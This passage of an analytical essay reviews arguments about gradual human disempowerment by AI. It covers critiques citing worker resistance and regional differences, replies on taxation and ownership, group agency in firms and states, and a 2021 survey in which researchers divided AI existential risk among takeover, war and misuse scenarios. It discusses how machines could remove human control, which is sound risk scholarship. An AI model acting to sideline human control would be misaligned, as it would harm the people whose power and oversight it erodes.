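Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People organise in response to what they think is happening. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička expects conflict between people who live off the AI economy and people it has excluded, possibly long before machines can replace everyone.

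He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, so regions could end up in very different positions. This matters for existential risk because one powerful region where people kept control might preserve humanity's chance of recovery.

These are good reasons to reject a forecast of smooth decline, but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome. By Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance also works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist. A region that protected its workers might fall behind one that didn't.

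*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) finds the argument about the economy unconvincing as stated. For instance, people could own shares in AI companies, and governments could tax those companies. The essay takes more seriously a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, though it considers even this only possibly plausible. Another reply is that people could ask well-behaved AI advisers which policies would protect their influence. This advice would help many people, but a leader who followed it might lose to a rival who cared only about winning.

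Shares and taxes depend on laws, so this dispute is mostly about whether people would keep enough political power to enforce those laws. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the more drastic solution of developing AI in an economy that aims for sufficiency instead of growth. That would weaken the competitive pressure in Critch's story, but a country that tried it alone would still have to compete with countries that didn't.

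### Whether firms and states are the agents

These stories may involve agents that people miss because they tend to look for the agent inside a computer. The philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it represents how the world is, has goals for how the world should be, and can act on both. He and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can meet these conditions, and that its decisions may differ from what most of its members would choose.

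Suppose a company's three directors agree to let software approve all purchases if doing so is legal and would save money. The first director thinks it meets both conditions, the second thinks it is legal but wasteful, and the third thinks it would save money but is illegal. Two directors think it is legal and two think it would save money, so the company goes ahead, although only one director thinks it should. The decision comes from the company's procedure of judging each condition separately, and replacing a director might not change it. In a 2021 article, List points out that group agency and artificial intelligence both involve non-human agents with goals and raise similar problems of responsibility and regulation.

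On List's account, companies and governments are agents, but a market is not, because it has no procedure for adopting a goal. Critch deliberately avoids calling his processes agents. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* goes further than List and suggests that "superagents", such as nations and systems of ideas, already largely drive the development of advanced AI. List's definition covers a government with an AI programme but not an ideology, although an ideology can still influence many people who are agents.

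The wide claim is harder to judge, because it depends on whether any of these agents is aiming at the catastrophe or at a goal the catastrophe would serve. Fishing crews that each try to catch more can wipe out the fish, even though none of them wants that. Similarly, if companies each replaced workers to cut costs, they could together leave humanity powerless, and this might serve none of them because they would lose their customers too. Gradual disempowerment would then refute the wide claim, even though competent agents took every step. It would not refute the claim if some companies or governments worked to keep people from regaining power because this protected their profits or their rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so a real case would probably involve both unintended effects and deliberate efforts to keep people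 powerless.

The strict claim is easier to defend, because machines that replaced people in management, policing and lawmaking would have to act, observe the results and act again with considerable skill. But the argument does weaken the usual reason for believing it, since these machines could remove human control without any motive to gain control.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2021

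In June 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers who worked on AI risk. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including takeover by a superintelligent system, the two parts of Christiano's essay, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very uncertain about their answers.

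The survey is evidence that specialists had not settled on power-seeking agents as the only serious danger, but it doesn't measure how much of the risk they attributed to agents. Someone who gave a high probability to part one might have pictured narrow software, as Ngo did, or capable systems that pursue goals, as Christiano did. The survey also came before companies deployed agents that can work for hours on their own, so the same people might answer differently now.
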